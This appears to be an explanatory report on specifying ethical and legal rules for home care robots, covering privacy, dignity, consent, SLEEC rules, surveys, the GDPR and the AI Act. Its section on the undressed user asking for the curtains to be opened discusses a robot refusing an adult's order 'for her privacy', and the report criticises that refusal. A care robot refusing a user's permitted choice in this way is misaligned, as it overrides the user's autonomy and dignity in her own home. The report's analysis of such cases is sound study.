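# Specifying ethical and legal constraints for care robots when privacy, dignity, autonomy and urgency conflict

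## What care robots do and where their requirements conflict

A care robot does part of the work of looking after a person. It may remind someone to take a tablet, bring a cup from the kitchen, notice a fall or guide an arm into a sleeve. Its users are mostly old, ill or disabled people, and it works where they live, often in the bedroom. Without being told, a human carer who helps someone dress will ask before starting, draw the curtains and check that the room is warm enough, but a robot does these things only if its developers have provided for them.

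Researchers have therefore begun to write such expectations as rules that engineers can implement and testers can check. But sensible rules can require opposite actions at the same moment. For example, obeying the user's order may expose their body to people in the street, and calling for help quickly may send pictures of their body to strangers.

### Two robots

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that helps a person dress at home. Its arms pick up clothing and work close to the user's body. Several cameras film the user so that software can estimate posture and track limb movements. The robot understands spoken requests, speaks, and has a touch screen. The user wears a smartwatch that takes biometric readings and detects falls. The robot can open and close the curtains, switch the lights and read the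 temperature through the home's automation system, and it can send voice or video to a human support team over a separate link.

The robot's main job is to help the user dress. It also monitors the user's well-being with equipment it already has, using software to check the voice and face for signs of distress. A later description, the University of Toronto's *DressAssist (Assisted-Care Dressing)*, adds medication reminders and companionship to its duties. Sharing equipment is economical, but it causes much of the conflict between the robot's requirements. The camera that tracks an arm into a sleeve points at a half-dressed person, and it can also feed the video link. Townsend and colleagues wrote about the system while it was still under development, but assumed for the sake of argument that it was already in someone's home.

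The other robot, ALMI, is a research prototype for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It runs on PAL Robotics' TIAGo, a wheeled robot with one arm. The arm reaches only 87 centimetres and carries only 3 kilograms, according to the University of Toronto's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)*. A 3D camera on the head detects objects and people, and a laser guides the robot round the house. In the kitchen, ALMI talks the user through a recipe step by step, hands over ingredients and utensils, and reminds the user where to find things the robot cannot reach.

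Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) report in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* that potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define ALMI's two tasks, which are to help cook a simple pasta dish and to call emergency support if the robot finds the user on the floor or if there is a fire. The robot's arm can carry only 3 kilograms, so it cannot help a user up after a fall, and the user depends on the emergency call.

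### What is in use in late 2026

ALMI has been tested in simulation and with a real TIAGo robot in a home-like setting. *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* (Stefanakos, 2026) reports that in the home-like setting, the robot fetched objects and changed its route or waited when a person was likely to get in its way.

The machines that older people already live with mostly talk. According to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), the closest thing many of them have to a care robot, apart from a robot vacuum cleaner, is a smart speaker. ElliQ, a tabletop companion, extends the same idea. Li, Chen and Yu's *How large is China's companion robot market?* (2026) describes robots reciting poetry, leading tai chi and playing Chinese chess with residents at a nursing home in Shenzhen. It presents the robots as part of daily life there, although one had arrived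 that morning.

Care robots that give reminders have reached pilots in real homes. In Durham, New Hampshire, a university laboratory is trying out Stretch 4, a wheeled robot, with Brenda and Brian Marquis. Brian has a brain injury and dementia. The robot prompts him to eat lunch and drink water, and it asks him to answer yes or no before it plays an exercise video. Rule writers have to decide how much weight to give a yes or no from a user with these conditions.

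Robots that fetch things and do housework are still being trialled or have only been announced. Makers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoid robots in 2025, according to an International Federation of Robotics press release, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). Most current uses are specialised, and many need a remote human operator, who in a bedroom would be another person watching. *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reported in June that a Wuhan company planned to put 100 humanoids into ordinary homes on free trial from the third quarter of 2026. In Japan, the start-up Donut Robotics says it has worked experimentally with the care-home operator Charm Care since July (*Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model*, APOC Wire, 2026).

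Robots that touch the body are further behind. In *Into My Arms* (November 2026), Miller, Almheiri and colleagues report what they believe is the first transfer of a medical mannequin from bed to wheelchair by a humanoid robot without human intervention. The mannequin weighed 15 kilograms. The robot, AIREC, replayed movements from simulation without correcting them as it went, and some attempts failed. Holding a 50-kilogram person would take about 375 newton metres from each shoulder motor, but AIREC's motors are rated at 220. Miller and colleagues consider safety the more fundamental obstacle, because there is no guarantee that a typical learned controller will still move safely when the situation changes slightly. Earlier Japanese robots lifted people between 2006 and 2015, but a caregiver had to do key parts of the job, such as raising the legs.

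In recent laboratory studies of robot dressing, the robot pulls a single sleeve up one arm. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Dressing in Motion* (2026) with nine seated participants, who waved, used a phone or reached for an object while a robot arm put a vest, shirt or windbreaker on them. The new method had a success rate of 89%, and the sleeve covered 88% of the arm on average. However, participants had to keep still until the hand was in, and the sleeve covered only half the arm when they reached out to take something. Hao, Wang and colleagues used a similar set-up with force sensors in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025). Across the two studies, participants rated success, force, comfort and freedom to move, but were not asked about being seen or overruled.

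In China, the line between laboratory and use is less clear. A Shenzhen company has released care robots for toileting, bathing, feeding, lifting and dressing, and nursing homes and community centres in several places are piloting similar products, according to 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026). This press account is evidence of little more than the pilots' existence, but the pilots mean that rules for robots that handle undressed people already matter.

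### Four cases

A user has taken off her nightclothes but not yet put on a shirt when she tells her dressing robot to open the curtains. The robot controls the curtains so that she can give such orders. If it obeys, a neighbour may see her, but refusing would overrule an adult's decision about her own home and may upset her. The robot can't tell from the order alone whether she has thought about the neighbour and doesn't mind, or has forgotten that she is undressed.

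On another morning the robot detects distress in the voice of a user who is partly dressed. It can contact the support team by voice or by video. Video would let the team see an injury, or a garment caught round the neck, that a frightened person may be unable to describe. It would also show the user partly dressed to people who may be strangers. Townsend and colleagues included a voice-only call with this in mind, but the robot still has to decide when to use it, and asking the user takes time.

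ALMI finds its user on the kitchen floor and asks whether to call emergency support. He says no. He may be unhurt and embarrassed, or determined to stay out of hospital, but he may also have hit his head and be unable to judge. Because ALMI's users already have some cognitive impairment, it can be hard to tell a confused refusal from a considered one. Calling would override his decision and bring people into his home against his wishes, but not calling could leave him injured and without help.

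A daughter asks a dressing robot whether her father has fallen this week, what the watch has recorded and whether he seemed upset. The robot's equipment collects much of this information. One of the duties that Townsend and colleagues list is to keep sensitive personal information confidential unless the user permits disclosure. But the daughter may be the person who arranges his care and would act on the answer. Perhaps nobody ever asked him whether she may have the information, and perhaps he can no longer say. There is usually time to find out whether she may have it, but much less if he fell ten minutes ago.

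Better sensors would help a robot recognise each of these situations, but not decide what to do. Townsend and colleagues, following the philosopher John Horty, use "conflict" for a case where two actions each ought to be performed but it is impossible to perform both. Written rules conflict when no robot, however well built, could obey two or more of them at once in a given situation.

### The terms that rule writers use

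A principle is a general value, such as privacy, avoiding harm, or autonomy (people's control over their own decisions). A requirement is a condition that the finished robot must meet. Many requirements are functional, such as the arm being able to reach the wardrobe. Others concern how the robot treats people. Townsend, Calinescu and their co-workers write these as SLEEC rules, which state what the robot must do in a given situation. The name refers to the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural reasons behind the rules.

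Calinescu and colleagues give a simple, non-emergency example for ALMI. When the user's meal time comes, the robot must tell the user within ten minutes, unless the user is occupied, in which case it gives the reminder later. The arrival of meal time is the trigger, the event that activates the rule. Telling the user is the response, which here has a time limit. The "unless" clause is a defeater, which cancels or replaces the response when its condition holds. Whether the user is occupied is a measure, a condition the robot must be able to read.

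Measures deserve attention early, because someone must build a way for the robot to detect each measure that a rule mentions. A robot that cannot tell whether its user is busy cannot follow even the meal-time rule. "Undressed" and "distressed" are also measures, and an error about either is more serious than one that delays a meal.

Consent is legally valid permission. Assent is expressed agreement, such as a spoken yes, which a person can give without having the legal capacity to consent. When Brian Marquis says yes to the exercise video, he assents. A robot with speech recognition can register that yes but cannot determine whether it is legally valid consent. Calinescu and colleagues use assent as an observable proxy for autonomy, which no sensor can detect.

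Once the rules are precise and engineers have a mathematical model of how the robot behaves, they can use model checking, an automatic search through all the model's behaviours for one that breaks a stated property. For the meal-time rule, the program would search for any sequence of events in which the hour arrives, the user is free and the robot says nothing for ten minutes. If it finds one, it prints the sequence so that the engineers can see where the design went wrong. A variant called probabilistic model checking calculates how likely an outcome is. Stefanakos describes using it to estimate, before ALMI sets off, the chance that the robot will complete its mission. Both methods check only the model, so the real robot can still break a rule that was proved for the model, for example by mistaking a resting user for a busy one and announcing lunch late.

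### Why "respect dignity" cannot be tested

A tester can check the meal-time rule in an afternoon by setting the clock, leaving a participant idle for ten minutes and seeing whether the robot speaks. "Respect the user's dignity" can't be tested this way because it doesn't specify when the test begins or what counts as a pass. Two fair-minded observers could watch the same recording of a robot dressing someone and disagree about whether it complied, and the instruction would not help them decide who was right. Developers face this problem even before testing, because software cannot act on a word that doesn't correspond to any of the robot's readings or movements. Townsend and colleagues explain that abstract principles are not meant to settle how they apply. Applying them requires narrower standards fitted to a particular setting.

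Their own breakdown of dignity in adult care shows how much the word has to hold:

- address users by their preferred title, such as Dr or Rabbi
- let users do what they have said they would rather do themselves, such as making tea
- keep sensitive information confidential unless the user permits disclosure
- arrange the home so that the user can move about easily, for example by leaving doors open
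- make help with religious vestments part of the care routine.

A tester could check most of these requirements with little further work, but they sometimes conflict. An open door helps a person get around the house, but it also lets a visitor see in while that person dresses. "Respect dignity" would be a reason both to leave the door open and to close it.

Townsend and colleagues warn that a set of rules about privacy specifies certain key features and makes them workable, but does not necessarily capture everything that respect for privacy may involve. A robot could pass every test and still treat its user badly in some way that nobody had thought to include in the rules.

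## Stating what privacy and dignity require

Privacy and dignity each have at least three meanings. The differences matter to developers because a robot can satisfy one meaning and violate another. For example, a robot that records nothing may still enter the bathroom while someone is bathing.

### Bodily, informational and social privacy

Bodily privacy is control over who sees, touches or comes near one's body and private space. A neighbour looking through the window affects it, and so does a robot that enters the bathroom without knocking. Informational privacy is control over what others record about one and who receives it. It covers smartwatch readings and camera pictures, as well as simple facts, such as that the user fell on Tuesday. Social privacy is control over whom one meets, when and for how long. A robot that starts a conversation whenever it passes the armchair reduces social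 privacy even if it keeps its distance and stores nothing.

One event can affect all three. If a dressing robot opens its video link in the morning, a support worker sees the user's body, a server may keep the recording, and the worker is in effect an uninvited visitor. Blurring the picture would hide the user's body, but the worker would still be there uninvited.

All three definitions treat privacy as a matter of control. A woman who lets a nurse see her undressed, or tells her daughter about a fall, is exercising that control, so she has not lost her privacy. An observer who sees an open curtain therefore needs to know who decided to open it before judging whether anyone has breached her privacy.

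### Contextual integrity

Control over information is an awkward test of privacy, because nobody decides separately about every reading a smartwatch takes. In 2004 Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, proposed a different account, contextual integrity, in which privacy means that information flows according to the norms of its setting. A doctor who learns from a patient about their incontinence can tell the ward nurse without wronging the patient, but telling the patient's employer would violate medical norms.

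Nissenbaum describes an information flow by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the condition on which it passes, for example in confidence or with permission. A change in any of them can turn an acceptable flow into a breach, and a rule such as "keep health data confidential" leaves most of them unspecified. When a daughter asks the robot whether her father has fallen this week, the information is about the father, the robot would send it, the daughter would receive it, and it is a record of falls, but the condition is still unsettled. If he has agreed that she may ask about falls, the flow is acceptable. If she then asks what he said to a visitor, the kind of information has changed and his agreement does not cover it.

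A single tick-box for "data sharing" would hide how much people's willingness to share depends on who receives the data. *Robots gain guarded acceptance in elderly care if safety and trust align* (Seibo, 2025) describes a Japanese survey in which Chiba University researchers questioned 4,890 people, including older adults, relatives, caregivers and robot developers. About 80% of users would share data such as vital signs and voice recordings with health professionals for research, but only 40 to 50% would share them with robotics companies, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Study explores openness for home-care use*.

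Contextual integrity is harder to apply where a setting has no settled norms. A nurse who notices a resident crying may tell a colleague, while what the resident writes in a diary stays private, and people have not yet agreed whether a bedroom robot should be more like the nurse or the diary. Existing norms can also be bad, as when staff discuss a resident's bowels in front of him as if he were not there. Nissenbaum presumes that established norms should stand, and tests new information flows against people's interests and the purposes of the setting. Rule writers can draw good questions for users and staff from this approach, but they cannot use it to decide whether the robot may come into the bedroom, because it covers only information.

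### Three senses of dignity

In one sense, dignity is a status that nobody can lose. *"Oh, Dignity too?" Said the Robot* (Zardiashvili and Fosch-Villaronga, 2020) adopts a "minimum core" of dignity from legal scholarship. It holds that every human being has intrinsic worth simply by being human, that others should respect this worth and some forms of treatment are inconsistent with it, and that the state exists for individuals, not individuals for the state. Since nobody can lose this status, a rule cannot test for its loss and can only address how people are treated. If a robot leaves a woman with advanced dementia uncovered while it fetches a towel, she may feel no embarrassment, but the people who built and installed the robot have still failed to respect her.

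Dignity can also mean the experience of respect. Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021), in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, call this social dignity, because it changes with how other people treat us. They divide it into dignity-of-self, which is a person's self-respect and self-worth, and dignity-in-relation, which concerns how other people's behaviour conveys respect. A man who needs help on the toilet may lose some self-respect however kind the carer is, and a brusque carer can convey disrespect just by the way she hands him his tea.

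A third sense of dignity concerns what a person is able to do and be. Sharkey (2014), in *Robots and human dignity*, takes it from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which holds that a life worthy of human dignity requires a threshold level of ten central capabilities. These include the ability to form attachments and to live with and towards other people. A capability is an option, so a woman who can button her own shirt loses nothing by asking the robot to do it, but she loses that option if the robot always does it because it is quicker.

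*Demands of dignity* (2019) combines these senses of dignity. It treats dignity as an equal moral standing that people realise to varying degrees in self-respect, recognition from others and decent living conditions. It holds that only moral agents have duties to respect that standing. For robots, the corresponding norms describe how the machine ought to be. If a robot humiliates someone, the people responsible for it may therefore have failed in a duty, but the robot itself has not.

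### Whether a machine can give recognition

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006) make the best-known objection to robot care in *In the hands of machines*. When a cleaner asks a resident where she would like the armchair, the resident gets to decide, and another person gives her wish moral weight. The paper argues that this recognition is what lets her experience the decision as an exercise of autonomy. A robot that moves the chair on command satisfies her desire but provides no recognition.

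They also argue that a user who feels cared for by a robot is usually mistaken about what it is, because robots do not care about anyone. People want to have friends, not merely to believe they have them, so this mistake does not give them what they want, even if it comforts them. Anyone who deliberately causes this mistake deceives and manipulates the user, even if she is happier for it.

Sparrow and Sparrow also make an economic argument. They expected managers to use robots to cut staff costs, which at the time were about 75 to 80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes. For many frail people, the only regular human company comes from the staff who wash, dress and feed them or clean their rooms, so a robot that took over this physical work would also take away that company.

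Sparrow and Sparrow acknowledge some limits to their objection. They accept machines that help staff to lift people or carry trays, as long as staff hours do not fall. They also concede that machine monitoring may be welcome where visits from many people would intrude. Their case is strongest against a care home where only machines attend to residents in their bedrooms, and weaker against a robot that helps someone dress who then spends the day among friends.

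As a test, they propose a deliberative poll, in which a representative group of older people question experts at length before voting. The organisers would have to offer real alternatives, such as shorter visits from a human, rather than only a choice between a robot and nothing. Sparrow later took a firmer position. In *Robots in aged care* (2015), he argues that respect and recognition are objective elements of welfare, and that robots cannot provide them however happy the residents are. This is in tension with the poll, because if recognition is an objective good, a vote for robots would not show that people could do without it.

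Sharkey reaches a more divided conclusion, that robots could enhance dignity by restoring capabilities that frail people have lost, or damage it by blocking their access to essential ones. She adds that the approach still needs empirical work to adapt it to old age. Felber and colleagues doubt that it can settle hard cases. In their example, Anna, who visits her grandmother every week, buys her a companion robot. The visits become rarer but livelier, and the grandmother grows fond of the robot but misses Anna. The grandmother has gained an attachment and lost some affiliation, and Nussbaum's list provides no way to weigh the gain against the loss. Felber and colleagues prefer to ask about social dignity, and they find the robot acceptable because it helps to maintain the relationship, though their example leaves it unclear whether it does.

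Zardiashvili and Fosch-Villaronga, writing as lawyers, find that care robots can both support and undermine dignity. When a carer feeds someone, the two have to coordinate every mouthful, and the meal becomes a procedure. With a robotic arm, the person could eat alone or in company like anyone else. But robots may also objectify people, dehumanise care or create dependency. Zardiashvili and Fosch-Villaronga want dignity to be the legal basis for governing care robots, since critics find safety and data-protection rules inflexible and ethical guidelines unenforceable. They do not rule on particular robots. The minimum core of dignity would condemn gross abuse, but an engineer could not use it to decide whether a robot should do up someone's shirt.

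### Intimate care: a machine or a stranger

Felber and colleagues argue, contrary to the usual worry, that a robot may protect dignity-of-self better than a person could when someone needs help washing, dressing or using the toilet. Most adults do these things alone, partly to keep their dignity. A human helper intrudes on that solitude, whereas a machine is more like a tool. They would mostly leave cooking, eating, hair grooming and medical examinations to people, because company is part of the value of these activities. Zardiashvili and Fosch-Villaronga, however, see the feeding robot as a gain in dignity, so people who agree that dignity matters can still disagree about which tasks to give to robots.

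Felber and colleagues acknowledge that if someone needs help only with personal hygiene, a robot that provides it leaves them more isolated. Sparrow and Sparrow would press this objection. Felber and colleagues add that users should always be able to start and stop the help.

Stephen Milford, a theologian and medical ethicist at the University of Basel, draws the line in almost the opposite place. In an interview with Reinboth (2026), *Pflegeroboter werden uns entmenschlichen* ("Care robots will dehumanise us"), he accepts robots that carry samples or clear dishes but objects to giving them what he calls the dirty work, such as cleaning up urine, faeces and vomit. He does not want a robot to clean the patient while the carer fetches a cup of tea. Western societies regard these fluids as contaminating, he argues, and push the people who deal with them to the margins. Milford admits that he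 too would be embarrassed if someone had to wipe him, but he thinks people should practise being vulnerable in front of others and helping others who are vulnerable.

Reinboth asked Milford what entitled him to tell people what to want. Milford answered that societies sometimes override individual wishes for the common good, as with seat belts and speed limits. The comparison is weak because a seat belt barely inconveniences the driver and prevents injuries that anyone can count. Compulsory washing by a human would distress an embarrassed person every morning, in return for a change in social attitudes that nobody has measured. Milford traces his conviction, which he calls unscientific, to an illness in which his wife nursed him. Care from a wife also differs from care from a rota of strangers. His argument supports keeping human help available more than it supports withholding the machine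 from someone who wants it.

### What people say they would choose

Surveys partly support the claim that people prefer machines for intimate tasks. Lee, Yeung and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of assistance preferences of older adults with different functional dependence levels*, interviewed 385 people aged 65 or over in public places in Hong Kong. They asked participants to imagine a robot that did domestic tasks as well as a human could, and to rate each task from 1 (only a human) to 5 (only a robot), with 3 meaning no preference.

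| Task | Independent (197 people) | Partly dependent (98) | Dependent (90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathing | 1.86 | 3.37 | 3.56 |
| Getting dressed | 2.51 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Eating | 2.48 | 2.33 | 2.38 |

People who needed no help clearly preferred a human to bathe them, while those who needed help slightly preferred the robot. For dressing, the groups that needed help had almost no preference. All three groups preferred a human for help with eating, which fits the distinction Felber and colleagues make between washing and meals.

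*The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* (Schönmann, Bodenschatz and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment with 1,273 American adults. Each participant imagined living in a nursing home and read about either a human or a robot caregiver, who brought a glass of water in one scene and helped with personal hygiene in another. Participants rated their comfort from 0 to 6. For hygiene, the human scored 3.93 and the robot 3.37, and for the glass of water, the scores were 4.84 and 4.06. Participants were less comfortable with the robot in both scenes, but contrary to the researchers' prediction, the gap was smaller for the intimate one.

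Among the 114 participants who said they needed nursing care, comfort did not differ significantly between human and robot caregivers. Only 57 of them read about a human and 57 about a robot, so the experiment could have missed a modest preference. The researchers suggest that these participants were comparing the robot with care as they knew it, while the other participants may have had an ideal carer in mind.

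Other findings count against using robots for personal care. Becker's Hospital Review's *One-third of Americans see AI and robotics providing future care* reports a survey of 1,439 American adults in which 35% would let a robot help them dress, use the bathroom and move about. All 18 people with physical disabilities interviewed for *Care-receivers with physical disabilities’ perceptions on having humanoid assistive robots as assistants* accepted some robot help, but they ruled it out for certain tasks, mainly personal care such as showers, toileting and transfers. They did so mainly because they distrusted the robot's abilities. Some needed help with catheters or bowel care that varied slightly from day to day, and they wanted to talk the carer through it. A more capable robot might overcome that objection, but it would not satisfy the dementia-care recipient in *User requirements for an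 emotion-intelligent autonomous care robot in long-term care* who said "I don't want a robot touching me" and praised the women who help with washing.

An older woman interviewed for *Does Humanness Matter* would rather have a robot bathe her than a succession of different caregivers, because she disliked so many people seeing her in that state. The argument for using robots depends on this comparison, but the two larger studies did not make it. They compared a robot with an unspecified human, who might have been a trusted nurse or a stranger. No participant in either study had experienced robot bathing, and Lee and colleagues excluded people with a diagnosis of cognitive impairment.

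These answers justify asking each user about each task, and asking again as their needs change, rather than setting a single default for everyone. A user's preference for the robot should not count as proof that it protects their privacy. Felber and colleagues note that people feel less observed by a robot that does not look human, although such a robot may still be able to identify them or eavesdrop.

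### Residents, relatives and staff in a Swiss nursing home

People who live or work with a robot's user may want different things from it. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) studied this in a Swiss nursing home. The planned robot would find a resident, remind them of a therapy appointment, walk with them to the therapy room, talk with them on the way and hand them over.

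The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. Interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes. Zhong and Schmiedel first asked open questions about each of the robot's tasks. They then gave participants 14 cards, each naming and defining a value, and asked them to choose the three most important for each task. They also held two 90-minute focus groups. One consisted of staff, therapists and a bystander. In the other, three residents and a caregiver reacted to a real robot. One researcher sorted the transcripts into 315 codes, later merged into 104, and a colleague independently checked which values they expressed. The researchers identified 22 values, eight of which were not on the cards. Competence came up most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety.

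Privacy concerns were informational, physical or social. Physical privacy here means how accessible a person is to others, including in their own room, so it belongs under bodily privacy. One resident was content for the robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to ask permission first. Social privacy concerns included not wanting to deal with the robot every day and wanting to walk back from therapy alone.

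The groups disagreed most about the robot's use of personal information. Residents seemed willing to let it draw on their hobbies and former jobs for small talk. All three relatives disliked giving it information about the family, which is partly information about themselves. One caregiver thought family and health were unsuitable topics for the hallway, where only trivial matters belonged. This view expresses contextual integrity in everyday words, since the same remark could be acceptable in the resident's room. A bystander objected to the robot having information the resident had never given it, and preferred it to learn through conversation.

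Staff wanted the robot to report residents' condition at each handover. They generally agreed that conversations should stay confidential, but made an exception for physical and psychological health. One resident, however, expected anything they told the robot to stay confidential. Zhong and Schmiedel recommend that the robot ask for consent before reporting that a resident is unwell.

Respect also meant different things to different people. Residents associated it with making their own decisions, whereas two relatives wanted the robot to politely show some authority so that residents would follow it. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate someone who refused therapy, although all agreed that the resident should have the final word. They did not all agree on this for the walk back, where one caregiver said that safety came first because some residents cannot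 judge the danger. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot should negotiate, accept the resident's decision and then notify staff. This protects the resident's choice but somewhat reduces informational privacy, because staff learn of a decision that the resident may not have wanted to share.

Five residents in one home cannot show what older people in general want, and the robot did not undress or wash anyone. The study is better evidence that rule writers who consult only relatives or staff will miss things. *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* gives another example. The caregivers it studied opposed robot care for their relatives, and most saw it as a violation of family values. Their views show what families felt they owed their older relatives, but not whether those relatives would have preferred a robot's help in the bathroom.

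### Where privacy and dignity part

Privacy and dignity often require the same things. Knocking, covering a person during a wash and not discussing incontinence in the hallway serve both. Both can also conflict with safety. In a study that Zhong and Schmiedel review, Kim and colleagues described an older person who needed camera-based fall detection in the bathroom but asked for the filming to stop. Medical staff were concerned for the person's dignity and wanted to respect the request, while caregivers regarded observation as part of their duty.

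A robot that refuses an adult's request "for her privacy" may keep her from being seen but take away her control over who sees her. Suppose an undressed woman tells the robot to open the curtains and it declines. If she knows that she is undressed and that a neighbour may look, she has already decided who may see her, and bodily privacy consists in being able to make that decision. The refusal protects her privacy only if privacy means being unseen whether one likes it or not. It also damages her dignity, since she cannot live as she chooses in her own bedroom and may feel that a machine has corrected her like a child.

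If she has forgotten that she is undressed, a robot that silently obeyed her request for daylight would expose her in a way she had not chosen. Refusing would still be a poor remedy, because she only lacks information. The robot could tell her that she is undressed and that the window faces the street, and then let her decide. However, a user who hears this warning every morning may find it patronising.

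The case for refusing is stronger when the user cannot understand the warning. Her status does not depend on her ability to defend it, and a human carer who left her naked at a lit window would wrong her. But this argument is about protecting someone who cannot make the decision. If developers wrote it as a general privacy rule, it would apply to every user, including the woman who knows about the neighbour and doesn't mind.

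Even when the user refuses nothing, a care robot can also protect privacy without protecting dignity, or the reverse. A user who does not know that the robot is recording her may feel respected while she loses her informational privacy. Sparrow and Sparrow imagine a home staffed entirely by robots, where no human carer would see a resident undressed. They regard it as a dystopia because nobody would be there to recognise the residents as people.

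Even a requirement that is easy to test may not cover everything it is meant to protect. A robot could use a person's preferred title, as Townsend and colleagues recommend, and still talk to her as if she were a toddler. The observable signs below have similar gaps.

| Requirement | Sign that the robot meets it | Sign of a breach | What the sign leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily privacy | The robot knocks, explains why it has come and waits for permission | It enters, or points a camera at an undressed user, without asking | The user may say yes because she thinks she has no choice |
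| Informational privacy | Each transfer in the log matches a recipient, a kind of information and a purpose that the user accepted | Video or health details reach someone she did not accept | What the recipient does next, and what people nearby overhear |
| Social privacy | The robot leaves when told to and stays away for as long as the user asked | It keeps talking or returns early | A user who never sends it away may be lonely rather than content |
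| Dignity as status | A user who cannot respond gets the same covering and explanation as one who can | The robot skips these steps for a user with dementia | Equal treatment can be equally bad |
| Dignity as felt respect | The user says afterwards that she felt respected | She reports shame or pulls away | Some people get used to poor treatment, and others cannot report it |
| Dignity as living as one chooses | The robot carries out her choice and leaves her the steps she wants to do herself | It takes over a step or refuses an order without giving a reason | Whether she knew the relevant facts, and what nobody offered her |

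## Finding the legal duties that limit the choice

The law already settles some choices a rule writer might want to make. For example, a care agency in England cannot make a rule that its robots will ignore refusals from anyone diagnosed with dementia, even if relatives and staff would all welcome it. Finding such limits before asking users and carers what they want saves work.

In Europe, most of the law on care robots and their data comes from the European Union. Each country makes its own law on care, and the examples below come from England. The United Kingdom has kept its own version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the provisions discussed here are nearly the same in both versions.

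### How to sort a duty

Legal duties differ in how much choice they leave. A fixed duty has no exception that a care robot could use. In England, for example, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because their decision is unwise, and no care plan can change that. Other duties have stated exceptions, as when the GDPR bans the use of health data but lists conditions that lift the ban. A duty of judgement sets a standard, such as collecting only necessary data, and somebody has to decide what meets it.

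A duty's wording usually shows which kind it is. "Unless" and "except" introduce exceptions, while "necessary", "appropriate" and "reasonable" call for judgement. But an exception may appear many pages away from the duty it qualifies. The European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) contains dozens of safety requirements that look fixed. Under a general principle at the start of the same annex, however, if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer must come as close as possible. This principle does not excuse a robot that ignores a stop command, because making a robot stop is well within the state of the art. It matters more for the requirement that robots respond "adequately and appropriately" to people.

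In a set of SLEEC rules, a fixed duty becomes a rule without a defeater, or the developers meet it by leaving a function out. A stated exception becomes a defeater, and the robot needs a measure for the condition set out in the law. For a duty of judgement, the designer has to choose a value, such as how many seconds of silence count as no response, and should record who chose it and why.

Rule writers also need to know whom a duty binds and when it takes effect. These laws bind manufacturers, care providers, data companies or states, not the robot itself, so a duty that applies to a care home may apply to nobody when a family buys the same robot.

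### Health data and the GDPR

The GDPR defines health data as personal data about physical or mental health that reveal something about a person's health status. Smartwatch readings and a record of falls clearly qualify. A picture of an undressed body does not automatically qualify, and nudity is not on the GDPR's list of specially protected data, which includes health, ethnic origin and sex life. The picture is still personal data, but a rule writer who worked only from that list would give a nude photograph of a healthy person less protection than a record of that person's pulse.

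An organisation that wants to use health data must satisfy two articles. Article 6 requires a general legal ground, such as consent or a contract. Article 9 bans the use of health data unless a further condition holds. Three of its conditions matter most for care robots:

- the person has given explicit consent
- the data are necessary for health or social care, and the people responsible for them owe a duty of professional secrecy
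- the data are necessary to protect someone's vital interests, and the person they concern is physically or legally incapable of consenting.

Vital interests are interests essential to someone's life, so this condition would cover an urgent message about an unconscious father but not a weekly report to his daughter about falls. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, advises that organisations cannot use the condition for health data if the person can consent but refuses. If the man on ALMI's kitchen floor can still make the decision, his refusal therefore rules out this condition. A care agency might still rely on the social-care condition, but it would have to explain why his care required a call he had refused.

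The duty of data minimisation requires judgement. Data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for their purpose, and it is easy to overlook the requirement that they be adequate. For example, a voice link sends less data than a video link, but it may be inadequate if the support team needs to see whether someone is breathing.

Before processing personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment. In it, the organisation describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and what it will do about them. Where appropriate, the organisation must also ask the people affected for their views. If a high risk remains, it must consult the regulator before starting the processing. European regulators have published nine criteria and advise that meeting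 two is usually enough to require an assessment. A care robot meets at least three: sensitive data, vulnerable people and new technology. The assessment is also a good place to record the decisions that duties of judgement leave to the designer.

The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, so it may not cover a daughter who looks at her father's fall record on her own phone. It still applies to the company that stores the record.

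The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. They were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Rule writers should work from the existing text until the EU publishes an adopted amendment.

### Emotion recognition and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties according to the risk that an AI system poses. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face or voice. The dressing robot that Townsend and colleagues describe fits this definition because it checks the user's voice and face for signs of distress. But the Act's preamble does not count pain and fatigue as emotions, so the provisions on emotion recognition may not cover software that checks a face for pain, even though they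 cover software that checks it for distress.

Since 2 August 2026, deployers of emotion recognition have had to inform the people exposed to it. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the notice can be short and need not state the system's purpose, and that the duty also covers software that analyses recordings afterwards. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

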